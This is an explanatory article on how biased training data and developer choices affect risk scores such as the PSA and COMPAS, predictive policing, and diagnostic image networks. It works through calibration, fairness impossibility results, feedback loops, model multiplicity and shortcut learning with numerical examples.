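# Biased training data and developer-introduced bias in machine-learning systems for criminal justice and medical diagnosis

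## How risk scores and diagnostic models are built, and what bias means

Machine-learning systems in criminal justice and medicine use records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a defendant will return for trial or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. To build one, a developer gathers cases in which the answer is recorded, called the training data, and runs a program that looks for patterns connected with the answer. The finished model applies those patterns to new people. If the training data are wrong about some groups, or contain little about them, the model's estimates for those groups can be faulty. A developer can also deliberately introduce faults into the estimates.

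Most US states use at least one risk assessment tool before trial. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department map, covers tools for pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation decisions. Newer software is now used alongside these tools. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* (2026) mentions facial recognition in policing, software that summarizes court documents, and therapy bots on prison tablets.

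### From old records to a decision

Two invented people will serve as examples. A 22-year-old man, under arrest for burglary with an earlier charge still open, is waiting for a judge to decide whether to release him before trial. A 58-year-old woman has coughed for a month and has just had a chest X-ray.

The bail tool is built from court files on earlier defendants. The files on those whom judges released are mainly the useful ones, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. For each released defendant, the developer needs a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is a missed court date or a new arrest. The X-ray model is built from a hospital's archive of images, and its label is usually what a radiologist wrote about each image at the time. A proxy is something on record that stands in, imperfectly, for what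 one wants to know. An arrest is a proxy for a crime, and a radiologist's finding is a proxy for disease.

The features come next. These are the facts that go into the model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score for bail decisions, has nine. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide for courts, lists them: age at arrest, a violent current offence, another pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before then, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA uses them to make three separate predictions: failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The young man's open charge counts towards all three. The PSA does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

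Training gives each feature a weight. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) traces the PSA's weights to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a feature, and each b is a number fitted to the past cases as closely as possible. Suppose the b for a pending charge is 0.7. Since e to the power 0.7 is about 2, a pending charge doubles the odds of a new arrest when the other features are equal. For example, it would raise a probability of one in five (odds of 1 to 4) to one in three (odds of 1 to 2). This factor of 2 is called the odds ratio. The PSA's developers rounded such ratios into points, which makes scoring easier and was meant to help the tool work in new places. The result is a formula whose weights were derived from data once and stay the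 same until someone revises them.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, staff in most jurisdictions look up the nine facts in local databases and software computes the score. Points for failure to appear and for a new arrest become scores from 1 to 6, while violent arrest gets only a flag, present or absent. The organization's *How the PSA Works* tells courts to use a release conditions matrix, a locally designed table that links scores to conditions of release. The judge weighs the result with everything else and, the organization stresses, keeps full discretion.

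The image network that reads the woman's X-ray takes in the brightness of every pixel, rather than features chosen by people, and passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in those layers in small steps until the output agrees with radiologists' labels as often as possible. Suppose the output for her X-ray is 0.31 and the clinic has set a threshold of 0.30. The software moves her film to the top of the reading list, and a radiologist decides whether she needs a CT scan. With a threshold of 0.40, her film would have kept its usual place in the list. Training data can't determine the right threshold, so someone has to choose it by weighing missed tumours against false alarms.

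### Where each kind of model is in use

Courts usually use points scores and regressions, which work from a short table of facts. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had the PSA, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Some US courts consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, and corrections agencies use similar instruments when deciding on release. Prisons may be moving towards more complex software. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026), written for the Council on Criminal Justice, covers AI-powered classification tools in state prisons as one of its three subjects, though the uses it examines are hypothetical.

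Image networks are used mainly in radiology, where they mark suspected findings or reorder the list of images waiting to be read. Researchers who study bias often build both kinds of model. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained regressions and similar models on tabular data, including a dataset on US defendants. They also trained image networks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

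A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and further training turns it into a program that answers questions. A clinician can type in a patient's history and ask for a diagnosis, without anyone first assembling labelled cases of a particular disease. But the training data are very hard to describe, let alone check. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one test in emergency care, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of real patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The hospital had already treated these patients,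 so the model's answers did not affect their care.

### Error rates, base rates and calibration

Suppose a tool gives each of 200 defendants a high or low risk score, the court releases them all, and a year later someone checks which of them have been arrested again.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high score | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Group A, low score | 4 | 36 | 40 |
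| Group B, high score | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Group B, low score | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. It is 40% in group A (40 of 100) and 20% in group B.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged. In group A, 60 people had no new arrest and 24 of them had a high score, so the rate is 40%. In group B, it is 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool missed. It is 4 of 40, or 10%, in group A and 8 of 20, or 40%, in group B.

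Calibration instead concerns how often the outcome occurs among people with a given score. A tool is calibrated across groups if that frequency is the same in each group. This tool is calibrated because 60% of people with a high score were arrested again in both group A (36 of 60) and group B (12 of 20), as were 10% of people with a low score in each group.

The vendor can therefore be right that a high score means the same for everybody, while a defence lawyer is also right that people in group A who will not be arrested again are four times as likely to get one. The arithmetic is the same for a model that predicts tumours instead of new arrests, but the consequences of errors differ. A false positive can deprive a defendant of his liberty, while in cancer screening a false negative is usually more dangerous.

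### What a high average leaves out

The tool was correct for 156 of the 200 people, or 78%. Its accuracy was 84% in group B and 72% in group A, a difference the overall figure doesn't show.

The best-known medical accuracy figures of 2026 are averages too. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system the company had tested on simulated cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that earlier medical models mostly took in all the symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, while MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts that works in steps. The panel chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in.

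Microsoft's AI diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These wide margins are good evidence that the system can work out a hard diagnosis from a case file.

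The average accuracy figures do not show whether the system performs differently across groups of patients. Suppose 50 of the 304 cases came from one minority, and the system solved 29 of those (58%) and 224 of the other 254 (88%). The average would still be 83%. Researchers cannot calculate a false positive rate from the journal cases either, because none of the patients in them was healthy. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians but not with specialist teams. It plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, but it has given no start date.

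### Statistical error and unfair treatment

Statisticians use "bias" to mean error that consistently leans in one direction. Random errors in a large data set tend to cancel out, but systematic ones do not. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated sensor, which skews readings in one direction, so that a model trained on them will reproduce the skew. Lawyers use the word to mean unfair treatment, and US courts recognise two forms: disparate treatment, in which a decision deliberately disadvantages a protected group, and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule has a discriminatory effect.

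Emory and Grossman separate the two ideas with a loaded die, which has the same tendency however it is used. A gambler who secretly brings a die that favours sixes is cheating, but pupils who openly build the same die because their teacher has promised better marks for sixes are doing the exercise as set.

They also hold that discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong. If police patrolled every district evenly, every arrest were for a real offence, and group A had the higher base rate because it is poorer, a score built on those records could be free of statistical error and still produce the table above. A member of group A who would have stayed out of trouble would have a 40% chance of a high score, compared with 10% in group B. People will disagree about whether that is unfair, and better measurement would not settle the disagreement.

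### Five ways for bias to enter

Bias can enter through who is in the data, what was recorded as the outcome, how the inputs were measured, and the developer's choice of proxy and other decisions.

Under-representation means that the training data hold too few cases from a group for a model to learn that group's patterns well. In the skin photographs that Ceccon and colleagues used, 86% of the images show lighter skin. A model may also perform poorly in places or periods that its training data don't cover. Emory and Grossman give the example of a tool trained on litigation from some jurisdictions, which may fail in others where procedure and precedent differ. They also warn that any model can become outdated as conditions diverge from those in its training data.

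Label bias is a difference between groups in how often the recorded outcome, or label, is wrong. Ceccon and colleagues point to heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods, which puts more of their residents' offences on record, and to patients with poor access to care, whose illnesses go undiagnosed. People who label data by hand also have their own biases. According to Emory and Grossman, junior lawyers who review batches of almost entirely irrelevant documents still mark some as relevant, because finding nothing feels like not doing their job.

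Inputs can introduce errors even when the label is accurate. If a finger sensor overestimates oxygen levels in people with dark skin, any model that uses its readings will take in that error. A conviction missing from a county's database adds no points to a PSA score, so two defendants with the same criminal history can receive different scores. Image networks can also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the condition of interest. For example, if a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, a network can learn to predict illness from the look of that scanner's images.

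If a proxy is badly chosen, the records may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. One US health algorithm predicted spending to find the sickest patients, so it missed sick people on whom the health system had spent little. Ceccon and colleagues use "proxy" differently, for a feature that reveals group membership, as a first name on a résumé often reveals gender. Such features are why deleting race from the inputs does not make a model blind to race.

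Developers use their judgement to set the threshold, choose which features to keep, and decide which groups to test the model on. There are usually many possible models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals or groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Choosing among them affects how people are treated, whether or not the person choosing knows it. Emory and Grossman note that a developer who adjusts weights to offset a disparity also builds in assumptions about its size and cause. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can also deliberately corrupt its training data, which is called data poisoning.

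### Two kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when people cannot inspect the reasons for its outputs, sometimes because the model is too complex. The standard version of VGG16, the network that Ceccon and colleagues trained on skin photographs, has about 138 million weights. Someone who has all the weights can reproduce any output but may still be unable to explain it in a way a patient would accept.

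The other obstacle is secrecy. Even a simple formula may be kept as a trade secret. A court could quickly fix that by ordering its owner to disclose it, but disclosure would do little to make the skin network understandable. A commercial language model usually has both problems. The PSA has neither, since its factors and weights are public, though people may still object that it predicts arrests rather than crimes.

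### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models not yet built, but it does not establish whether a given court's data meet those assumptions.

Researchers who deliberately add flaws to training data know exactly what they changed, so they can trace effects to specific flaws. They can also test their models on data without those flaws, as Ceccon and colleagues did, which no court can do. The effects may differ in size in a working court or hospital, where flaws occur together and are not labeled. A related experiment changes one detail about a defendant or patient and keeps the rest the same, so any change in the output comes from that detail. This method does not detect bias that operates through the other details.

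An audit tests a finished system's outputs, usually by comparing them across groups. Auditors can test a secret system as well as an open one if they can get its outputs. They can find a disparity this way much more easily than they can find its cause, and an auditor who treats arrests as an accurate record of crime carries any flaws in the arrest data into the audit.

Output statistics rarely show whether bias was intended. Establishing intent requires source code, internal documents or testimony. Because these tend to surface through leaks, lawsuits and investigations, the known cases are a poor guide to how common deliberate bias is. Several of the best-documented cases involve fixed formulas or hand-written rules. They prove that people have built bias into software, but they don't show how easily someone could build it into a model that learns from data, or hide it there.

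Experiments with judges and clinicians measure whether a biased output changes a human decision, often using written case descriptions, with nobody's liberty or health at stake. Court records cover disputes with real stakes, but only those in which somebody knew enough to object.

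## What can be proved about biased data

Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, before trial, and 20% of each group commit a new offence. Police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 60% of its reoffenders and only 30% of group A's. The records then show new arrests for 12% of group B and 6% of group A, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

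A model trained on these records will estimate twice as much risk for group B as for group A, as long as its features reveal each person's group. If the court treats any risk above 10% as high, it will classify everyone in group B as high risk and nobody in group A. This classification is wrong for the 800 people in group B who will not offend and the 200 in group A who will.

Checking the score against the same records cannot reveal the mistake. The score is calibrated to arrests, since 12% of the people with a score of 12% do have a new arrest. But the records count 140 reoffenders in group A and 80 in group B as successes, and the check repeats this error. More data of the same kind would only make the 6% and 12% estimates more precise.

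Incomplete records don't have this effect if they are equally incomplete for everybody. If police arrested 45% of reoffenders in both groups, the records would show 9% for each. The scores would be too low, but they would not favour either group.

Someone who knew the two arrest rates could correct the figures by dividing by them, since 6% divided by 0.3 and 12% divided by 0.6 both give 20%. But the arrest rates have to come from outside the records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

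In medicine, the same arithmetic usually hurts the group with the lower score. If doctors diagnose 30% of the cases of a disease in group A and 60% in group B, a model trained on diagnoses will rank group A's patients as healthier than they are, giving even lower priority to people whose illness doctors already overlook. A hospital can check for this gap by testing a random sample from each group for the disease, but courts have no equivalent test for unrecorded crimes.

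### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting useful features to improve predictions and the rest to have little effect after training. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that this approach can fail when the label is biased.

Suppose two men have three past arrests each. Police make an arrest for 60% of offences where the first man lives and 30% where the second lives, so the first has committed five offences and the second ten. Suppose also that the average person in their situation commits two offences in a comparable period, and that each man's future offending will fall halfway between his own past and that average. The first man will then commit 3.5 offences and the second 6, but at their local arrest rates the first can expect more arrests,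 2.1 compared with 1.8.

A model that uses only the arrest records gives both men the same score. If it also uses their neighbourhoods, it gives the first man the higher score, which is accurate as a prediction of arrests but not of crimes.

The general result compares a simple prediction of a recorded proxy, which uses a set of features X, with a complex one, which also uses a feature Z. Suppose that, among people with the same X, the complex prediction tends to be higher where the true outcome is lower, or has no linear relation to the true outcome. Then the simple prediction is at least as close to the true outcome, as measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth. When Z enters the prediction as a weighted term, Z is better left out if, with the other features held fixed, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the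 true outcome, or the reverse.

A developer can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data, but usually has to make an assumption to calculate the correlation with the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody had data on actual reoffending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler model did better if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, and the more complex model did better if they offended sufficiently more. Nobody can tell from the county's records which is the case.

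For health care they could measure need, which they defined as having at least three chronic diseases the following year. They trained two models to predict patients' future costs, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, made to protect privacy. The model with fewer features found more high-need patients at every programme size, and selected more Black patients.

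The usual advice to add more information does hold when the gap between proxy and truth is random noise, unrelated to any of the features. There may also be ways to keep rich data and limit the damage. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had models work from scores on meaningful criteria, which someone still has to choose. On applications to a master's programme, this reduced group disparities and improved measures of the selected cohort's quality.

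### How average error favours the larger group

Even with perfect labels, a model can work badly for a small group. Most training methods minimize the average error, and a large group contributes more to that average. Suppose a hospital sets a single cut-off on a blood test using data from 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, whose normal levels differ. Group A's error rate then counts nine times as much as group B's in the average.

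| Cut-off | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 |
| 40 | 135 (15%) | 10 (10%) | 145 |

Training will result in 50, which leaves group B with an error rate of 30% when 10% was possible. With these error rates, the result would change only if group B made up more than a third of the patients.

The conflict arises because the same cut-off applies to everyone. Separate cut-offs would reduce the total to 55 errors, but the model would need a way to tell the groups apart and enough cases from group B to find the right value. A flexible model may learn separate cut-offs without being designed to, which could be one reason Ceccon and colleagues found under-representation less harmful in their experiments than researchers commonly assume.

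### Why error rates differ when base rates do

Unequal error rates can appear even when the data have no faults, such as label bias or small samples. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed this with an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) to the base rate p and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome.

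The equation takes only a few steps to derive. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

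Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 300 people have the outcome. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 people without it, so its false positive rate is about 17%.

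A developer can equalize the false positive rates at 17% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74% of the people in the first group who have the outcome. Equalizing the rates at 40% with the same PPV is impossible, because the tool would have to catch 140% of the people in the second group who have the outcome. The developer could instead let the PPV differ, but then a flagged person's chance of having the outcome would depend on their group.

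Chouldechova analysed Florida data on the COMPAS risk score, in which the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Any threshold that gave both groups the same positive predictive value would therefore have produced some difference in their error rates.

### Three conditions that rarely hold together

Chouldechova's equation applies to tools that sort people into high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

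- Calibration within each group: of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

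Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose each is the same in both groups. The average score in a group with base rate p is then (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this average equal to p, so p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is y = 1 and x = 0, where the fraction is undefined and the tool is never wrong.

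In the earlier table of 200 defendants, the tool is calibrated if the high score is 0.6 and the low score is 0.1. People with no new arrest then have an average score of 0.30 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and people with a new arrest average 0.55 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Even when base rates are equal, the only score guaranteed to meet the conditions is one that gives everybody the same number. The theorem covers any method of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so replacing the software with a person does not remove the conflict.

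A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence of biased data or bad intent, because accurate records with unequal base rates will also produce one. The absence of a gap is not reassuring if the records are wrong. Both results use whatever outcome the analyst supplies, and a difference in recorded base rates may come from policing, as the difference between 6% and 12% did in the opening example.

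### How predictions feed back into the records

So far the records have stayed fixed while the model learned from them. In predictive policing, where software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols, the model's output also affects which incidents are recorded next.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded incidents in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer goes to the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn before the next day's draw.

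Even when crime is equally common in both areas, the proportion of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting mixture and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols that go to B approaches 100% in the long run. The officers in this model never record a false incident or overlook more crime in one place than another. The error comes entirely from collecting data only in the places they visit.

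Reports from residents weaken the effect, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Suppose residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, and the system gives their reports the same weight as officers' discoveries. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, under the paper's formula, about 53.6% of patrols then go to B in the long run. This is slightly above the correct share of 52.4% and far below 100%. The runaway result therefore matters most for offences that police find themselves, such as drug possession, and much less for burglary, which victims usually report.

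Ensign and colleagues also proposed a repair. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the system should discard 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and in simulations the urn then settled near the true ratio. The researchers acknowledge that the repair might fail unless officers and residents record crime at its true rate. They suspect that tools for predicting reoffending have a similar problem, since courts learn outcomes only for the people they release.

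Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated the feedback loop with data from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's to estimate that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But in 2010 police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

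Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a policing software company, on the records for every day of 2011. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast for the surrounding area. From the old records alone, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. When they added 20% more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, its forecasts increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

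There are fair objections to the Oakland study. The Markup (2021) noted that it did not use predictions from a working police system, and PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company explained that police can enforce drug laws selectively, which rather supports the researchers' view of drug-crime records. The survey also locates drug users at home, though some buy or use drugs elsewhere. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than selling, and that the feedback effect would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. Lum seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the 20%, which is an assumption.

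PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but not that either was free of bias, since both could have relied on the same skewed records.

### Many equally accurate models

A developer can usually choose among many models of about the same accuracy, a situation called model multiplicity. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of all models whose accuracy falls within a small margin of the best possible.

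Developers can choose either prediction with little loss of accuracy when a person's outcome is close to a coin toss. Suppose the true chance that a defendant will miss court is 49%. Predicting that he will appear is right 51% of the time, and predicting that he will miss court is right 49% of the time. A developer who reverses 50 such predictions among 1,000 people should expect one additional error, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If all 50 people belong to one group of 500, the share of that group labeled high-risk rises by 10 percentage points.

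The freedom to choose among equally accurate models can also be used to close a gap between groups. Dai and colleagues looked for the smallest loss of accuracy that would give two groups positive predictions at equal rates. The loss was less than half a percentage point on a German credit dataset and a US health dataset, and slightly more than two points on an income dataset. Models picked at random from the equally accurate ones were much less fair than the fairest. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers allowed any pattern of predictions, including patterns that ordinary training might never produce.

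Individuals can get different answers from similarly accurate models even when no one has deliberately made the models differ in this way. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy among the copies, except for two networks. Yet the diagnosis depended on the choice of copy for 1.2% of images in one set of blood cell networks and for 50% in one set of breast ultrasound networks.

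Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the cases on which they disagree to a doctor. This helps with arbitrary differences between the models but not with a fault they share. Fifty networks trained on the same biased labels may all give the same wrong answer.

A developer who must choose among such models cannot defend the choice on accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) concludes that developers may owe a clear justification for the one they pick. Developers also have latitude in how they test the model. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that a fairness measure can vary widely for the same model depending on the evaluation method, so a developer could look for the method that gives the most flattering result.

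### The size of the bias and the choice of measure

Finding out how far real records depart from the truth requires measurement, and good measurements exist for only a few offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two. Research in Seattle compared drug arrests with surveys and field observations, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding. Neither study gives a figure that a developer could use to correct arrest records for burglary or assault.

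This gap matters for the argument that fairness reduces accuracy. In the opening example, a model that gave everyone a score of 9% would fit the arrest records worse than one that gave 6% and 12%, but its mean squared error against actual offending would be slightly lower. Both models fall 11 points short of the true 20% on average, but squaring the errors gives more weight to the second model's 14-point error for group A. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue on similar grounds that critics overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy in criminal justice. Their point holds wherever arrests exaggerate the difference between groups. But without reliable data on offending, nobody can assume that the true rates are equal.

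Better records would not settle which fairness measure to use. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one, but they explain the appeal of each. Without calibration, a score of 0.6 can mean more risk in one group than in another, which gives a judge who knows this a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently. Without balance, people who will never reoffend get higher scores in one group, although they have done nothing to deserve them.

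How much each failing matters depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova's analysis of harm concerns decisions in which a high score brings a harsher penalty. Some agencies instead use risk scores to offer extra support, so a false positive may give someone help they didn't need, while a false negative leaves someone without help they did need. A legislature or a hospital board can weigh these harms against each other, but a developer who sets a threshold has already done so.

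## Experiments that alter the training data

Proofs show how biased data can affect a model, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect on networks that read X-rays. Researchers train the same network several times on different data and compare the results. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* by varying the share of women in the training data.

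The researchers started with a US archive of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 diseases. They used it to build training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. The male and female images had the same number of cases of each disease, so that differences in disease frequency could not explain the results. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random selections and tested every network on men and women separately.

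They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex made up only 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was still significantly worse than with an even split. But networks trained on an even split did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and with a second archive, which held 224,316 images.

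Since little besides the patients' sex changed, this is strong evidence that a shortage of cases can cause worse diagnoses. It doesn't show that existing archives have a serious shortage of women, because women supply 43.5% of the images in the first archive and about 40% in the second, and the study tested nothing between 25% and 50%. Ceccon and colleagues found that under-representation did less harm than researchers assume, which is compatible with this result if a group needs enough cases rather than an equal share.

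A network could also score every woman too low and still have a perfect AUC for women, because this AUC compares sick women only with healthy women.

### A shortcut that doctors could read

Collecting more cases does not help when the cases contain a misleading pattern. The best-known example is a US project in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

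The records were correct. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that made them low-risk. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there, so the team chose a less accurate logistic regression.

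Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients in the test would also have received intensive care. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and doctors can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time an expert could remove it without retraining the rest of the model. This method still requires someone who knows enough medicine to recognize a misleading graph.

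### X-ray models that learned the source of the image

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Some had taken all their images of infected patients from one source and all their images of uninfected patients from another. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as the lettering on the films, therefore also distinguished infected patients from uninfected ones.

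In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

The published images might have shown unusually clear cases, which would make the Spanish ones harder to classify. To check this, the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop in performance remained. Simpler models did not do better at the new hospitals either.

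They then edited individual X-rays. A small marker on each film shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Putting a marker from a positive image into a negative one raised the estimated odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because the two sources had positioned patients differently.

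Testing at another hospital exposed these shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work at every hospital. For example, networks can recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network can use sex alone to improve its accuracy at both. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for a minority of their networks' performance.

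Careful data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check a dataset for one shortcut. Using them, the researchers found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. These checks cover only the shortcuts that the researchers thought to look for. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, where both positive and negative cases came from one region. These networks too did well on images from familiar sources and badly on images from others.

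### Missed illness in chest X-rays

A network that relies on hospital markers could harm patients from any group. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looks for harm to particular groups. The researchers trained networks on three public archives, and on a combination of all three with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients, to predict whether an X-ray showed no disease. They then calculated each group's underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of sick patients whom the networks wrongly classified as healthy.

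In the only archive that recorded race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. People who belonged to two of these groups often had an even higher rate. For example, the networks missed illness in Hispanic women more often than in white women. In one of the other archives, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, but that archive had only 37 relevant test images from patients over 80 and came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study there.

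The networks generally raised fewer false alarms for groups in which they missed more illness. Random errors would have increased both, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were selectively classifying these groups as healthy.

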